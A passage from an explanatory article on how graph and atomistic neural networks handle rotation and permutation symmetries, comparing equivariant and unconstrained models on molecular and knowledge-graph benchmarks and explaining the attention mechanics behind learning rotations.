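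However, symmetry alone can't explain most of the differences in the table. The last three networks all have rotation symmetry built in, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403, a much wider gap than the one between the plain network and EGNN. The networks also differ in how much geometric information their messages carry, and eSEN's exponent rose when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave it more detailed directional features.

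The results also don't directly contradict those for PET and the billion-parameter transformer. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh couldn't train ordinary transformers stably on this task, so they used a simple message-passing network as their unconstrained model. Each model had to fit on a single GPU.

Low prediction error may not be enough for a model with or without built-in symmetry. Chemists use interatomic potentials to simulate how atoms move, and a simulation can reach arrangements absent from the test data. Ananth and Yue (2026) prove in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* that a model with extremely small average errors in energy and force can still produce an almost entirely wrong distribution of arrangements. For example, the model may contain a false low-energy region where the simulation gets stuck. This is a worst-case result, and a version of it applies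 even to models with exact symmetries.

### Why rotations may be easier to learn than orderings

The models in these comparisons dropped rotation symmetry but kept permutation equivariance, at least in their final form:

| Model without built-in rotation symmetry | Result against equivariant models | Treatment of node order |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer of Brehmer and colleagues | About twice the loss at equal compute | Equivariant: attention without position encodings |
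| Plain network of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | Worse, with a growing gap | Equivariant: message passing |
| PET | About equal on crystals, mostly better on molecules | Equivariant: message passing with attention among neighbours |
| Transformer of Kreiman and colleagues | Better on energy, worse on forces | Order-dependent in pretraining, equivariant after fine-tuning |
| AlphaFold 3 | No controlled comparison | Chains have a real order |

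Brehmer and colleagues state that they tested no model without permutation equivariance. Whether their result extends to node order depends on how similar permutation symmetry is to the symmetry they studied.

Bigi and colleagues estimate how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to learn each symmetry. They assume the relevant atoms lie within 4 Å (ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre) and differences below 0.1 Å don't matter. The furthest atom can be anywhere on a sphere with an area of 4π × 4² ≈ 201 Å², which contains about 20,000 patches of 0.1 × 0.1 Å.

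This estimate is somewhat low. A rotation takes three numbers to describe, one more than a position on a sphere, because the molecule can still turn around the line through that atom. Dividing the angle of that turn into steps of the same size multiplies the count by about 250, to roughly 5 million. But 30 neighbouring atoms can be listed in 30! orders, or about 2.7 × 10³². Bigi and colleagues call learning permutation symmetry this way unfeasible, and note that nearly all modern graph networks for atoms build it in.

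Like the argument about the planets, both counts overstate the difficulty for learners that fit simple functions. Rotational symmetry is still easier to learn than permutation symmetry, because rotations can be arbitrarily small. A slight rotation barely changes the coordinates, so a smooth network that is accurate for one orientation is also accurate for nearby ones. Relabellings can't be made arbitrarily small. Swapping labels 1 and 4 in the triangle with a tail changes the entry for edge (1,2) from 1 to 0 and the entry for (2,4) from 0 to 1.

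Transformers also happen to be well suited to learning rotations. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to classify point clouds using randomly transformed copies of them. It learned rotations, shifts and changes of scale from relatively few copies, but needed far more for transformations that change angles, such as stretching, and still did worse on them.

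The attention scores explain how the network can learn rotation symmetry. If the rows of X are the points' coordinates, the scores are proportional to XBXᵀ, where B = W_Q W_Kᵀ is a learned matrix. Rotating the points turns X into XR, where R is a rotation matrix, and the scores become XRBRᵀXᵀ. If B is a multiple of the identity, R and Rᵀ cancel and the scores don't change. The network therefore only has to learn one suitable B, which works for every rotation. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a network with 16 rotated copies per object and found that its attention weights stayed nearly constant when new objects were rotated.

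Their transformer had no position encodings, so it was built to ignore the order of the points. Its success with rotations therefore doesn't show how well it would have learned to ignore that order.

### Learning to ignore the order of atoms

Kreiman and colleagues tested node order as what they call an extreme case. They added position encodings to their transformer, which broke its permutation equivariance, and compared its energy predictions for the same molecules across random atom orders. The predictions differed by less than 5 meV on average, which is under 5% of the model's error against the reference values.

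This is the most direct evidence here that a large model can learn to ignore order, but the task was easier than the one a fully connected network faces. The transformer still applied the same weights to every atom, and each atom's token contained its element and coordinates. The position encoding was an extra input that the model could learn to disregard, whereas a fully connected network has no underlying calculation that is independent of order. The result also measures only how consistent the predictions are, so it doesn't show that a model can learn the symmetry without losing accuracy or needing more data. Kreiman and colleagues don't recommend leaving permutation symmetry out, since it is easy to build in.

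### Graphs as tokens and walks

Molecules with known coordinates don't need explicit edges, but most graphs do. *Pure Transformers are Powerful Graph Learners* (Jinwoo Kim and co-workers, 2022) introduced TokenGT, which gives an ordinary transformer one token for each node and one for each edge. Each node v has an identifier p_v, a unit vector orthogonal to the other nodes' identifiers. The token for node v contains (p_v, p_v), and the token for an edge between u and v contains (p_u, p_v).

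Attention can then use dot products to find which edges touch which nodes. The dot product for node u and the edge u-v is p_u·p_u + p_u·p_v = 1 + 0 = 1, while for node u and an edge that doesn't touch it, the dot product is 0. Kim and co-workers prove that, with enough attention heads, such a transformer can approximate all 15 of Maron and colleagues' equivariant operations.

PCQM4Mv2 is a benchmark of more than 3 million molecules where the task is to predict an electronic energy gap. On this benchmark, a graph isomorphism network with an extra node connected to all the others had an average error of 0.108 eV. TokenGT, a nearly standard transformer, had an error of 0.096 eV with random identifiers and 0.091 eV with identifiers based on the graph's Laplacian. Graphormer, which builds the distances between nodes into its attention, had the lowest error, 0.086 eV. A nearly standard transformer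 can therefore beat basic message passing when it has millions of examples, but information about the graph's structure still helps.

TokenGT doesn't have to learn that node numbers are arbitrary, because its identifiers don't depend on the numbering. Random identifiers make the output vary between runs, but relabelling the graph doesn't change the probability of each output.

Other models turn a graph into sequences by taking random walks along its edges. They can record a walk without node labels by naming each node in order of its first appearance. In the triangle with a tail, the walk 4, 3, 1, 2, 3 becomes A, B, C, D, B. Swapping labels 1 and 4 changes the walk to 1, 3, 4, 2, 3, which still becomes A, B, C, D, B. In contrast, relabeling the nodes can change the input to a language model that reads a list of numbered edges.

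*To Learn is to Wander* (Tichelman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared walk-based models, which read graphs as sequences, with message-passing models on knowledge graphs, whose edges have types such as "is the capital of". Each model ranked possible answers to queries about missing edges. The score is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, so a model that always ranks it first scores 1. On 23 graphs with new nodes and new edge types, the message-passing models ULTRA and TRIX scored 0.345 and 0.368, while the walk-based models FLOCK and WANDER scored 0.369 and 0.378. The walk-based models were at least as accurate here, but they are also designed to treat node labels as arbitrary.

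### Adding symmetries for features and labels

While some designers of atomistic models have dropped rotation symmetry, designers of general-purpose graph models have been adding permutation symmetries. A graph foundation model is one trained network meant to work on many graphs, including ones with features and classes absent from its training data. An ordinary GCN can't do this, because its weight matrix has one row for each feature of a particular dataset.

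The order of the features in a dataset is as arbitrary as the order of the nodes, and so is the numbering of the classes. Let Y be a table with one row per node and one column per class, which records the known labels. The network f returns a table of the same shape with its predictions. The full requirement is

f(PAPᵀ, PXQ, PYS) = P f(A, X, Y) S

for all permutation matrices P, Q and S. P reorders the nodes, Q the features and S the classes. Reordering the features must leave the predictions unchanged, while reordering the classes must reorder the predictions to match.

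The rows and columns of X can now be reordered independently, as in Hartford's tables of users and films. According to Tichelman and colleagues, the 2025 design TS-GNN set out these requirements for node classification. WANDER meets them, and adds edge types, by giving every node a separate token for each feature and class and using the same weights for all tokens of the same kind. Because WANDER samples random walks, its equivariance holds for the distribution of outputs, not for each run.

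The clearest gain is that one set of weights works for any number of features and classes. NodePFN, an earlier foundation model with a fixed maximum number of classes, couldn't run on some of the test datasets.

Tichelman and colleagues tested the models on node classification in 26 graphs. WANDER averaged 68.2% accuracy without any training on these graphs, and another foundation model, GraphPFN, averaged 66.6%. A GCN trained and tuned separately on each graph averaged 60.6%, and TabPFNv3, a foundation model for tables, averaged 58.7%. The GCN was still clearly more accurate on some datasets, such as Roman Empire, where it scored 79.6% and WANDER scored 65.4%.

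These scores don't show how much of the accuracy comes from the extra symmetries, since the models also differ in architecture and training data. Treating features as interchangeable also has a drawback. If the third column contained a person's age in every dataset, WANDER couldn't store that fact in its weights. It would have to infer the column's meaning from the labelled nodes of each new graph.
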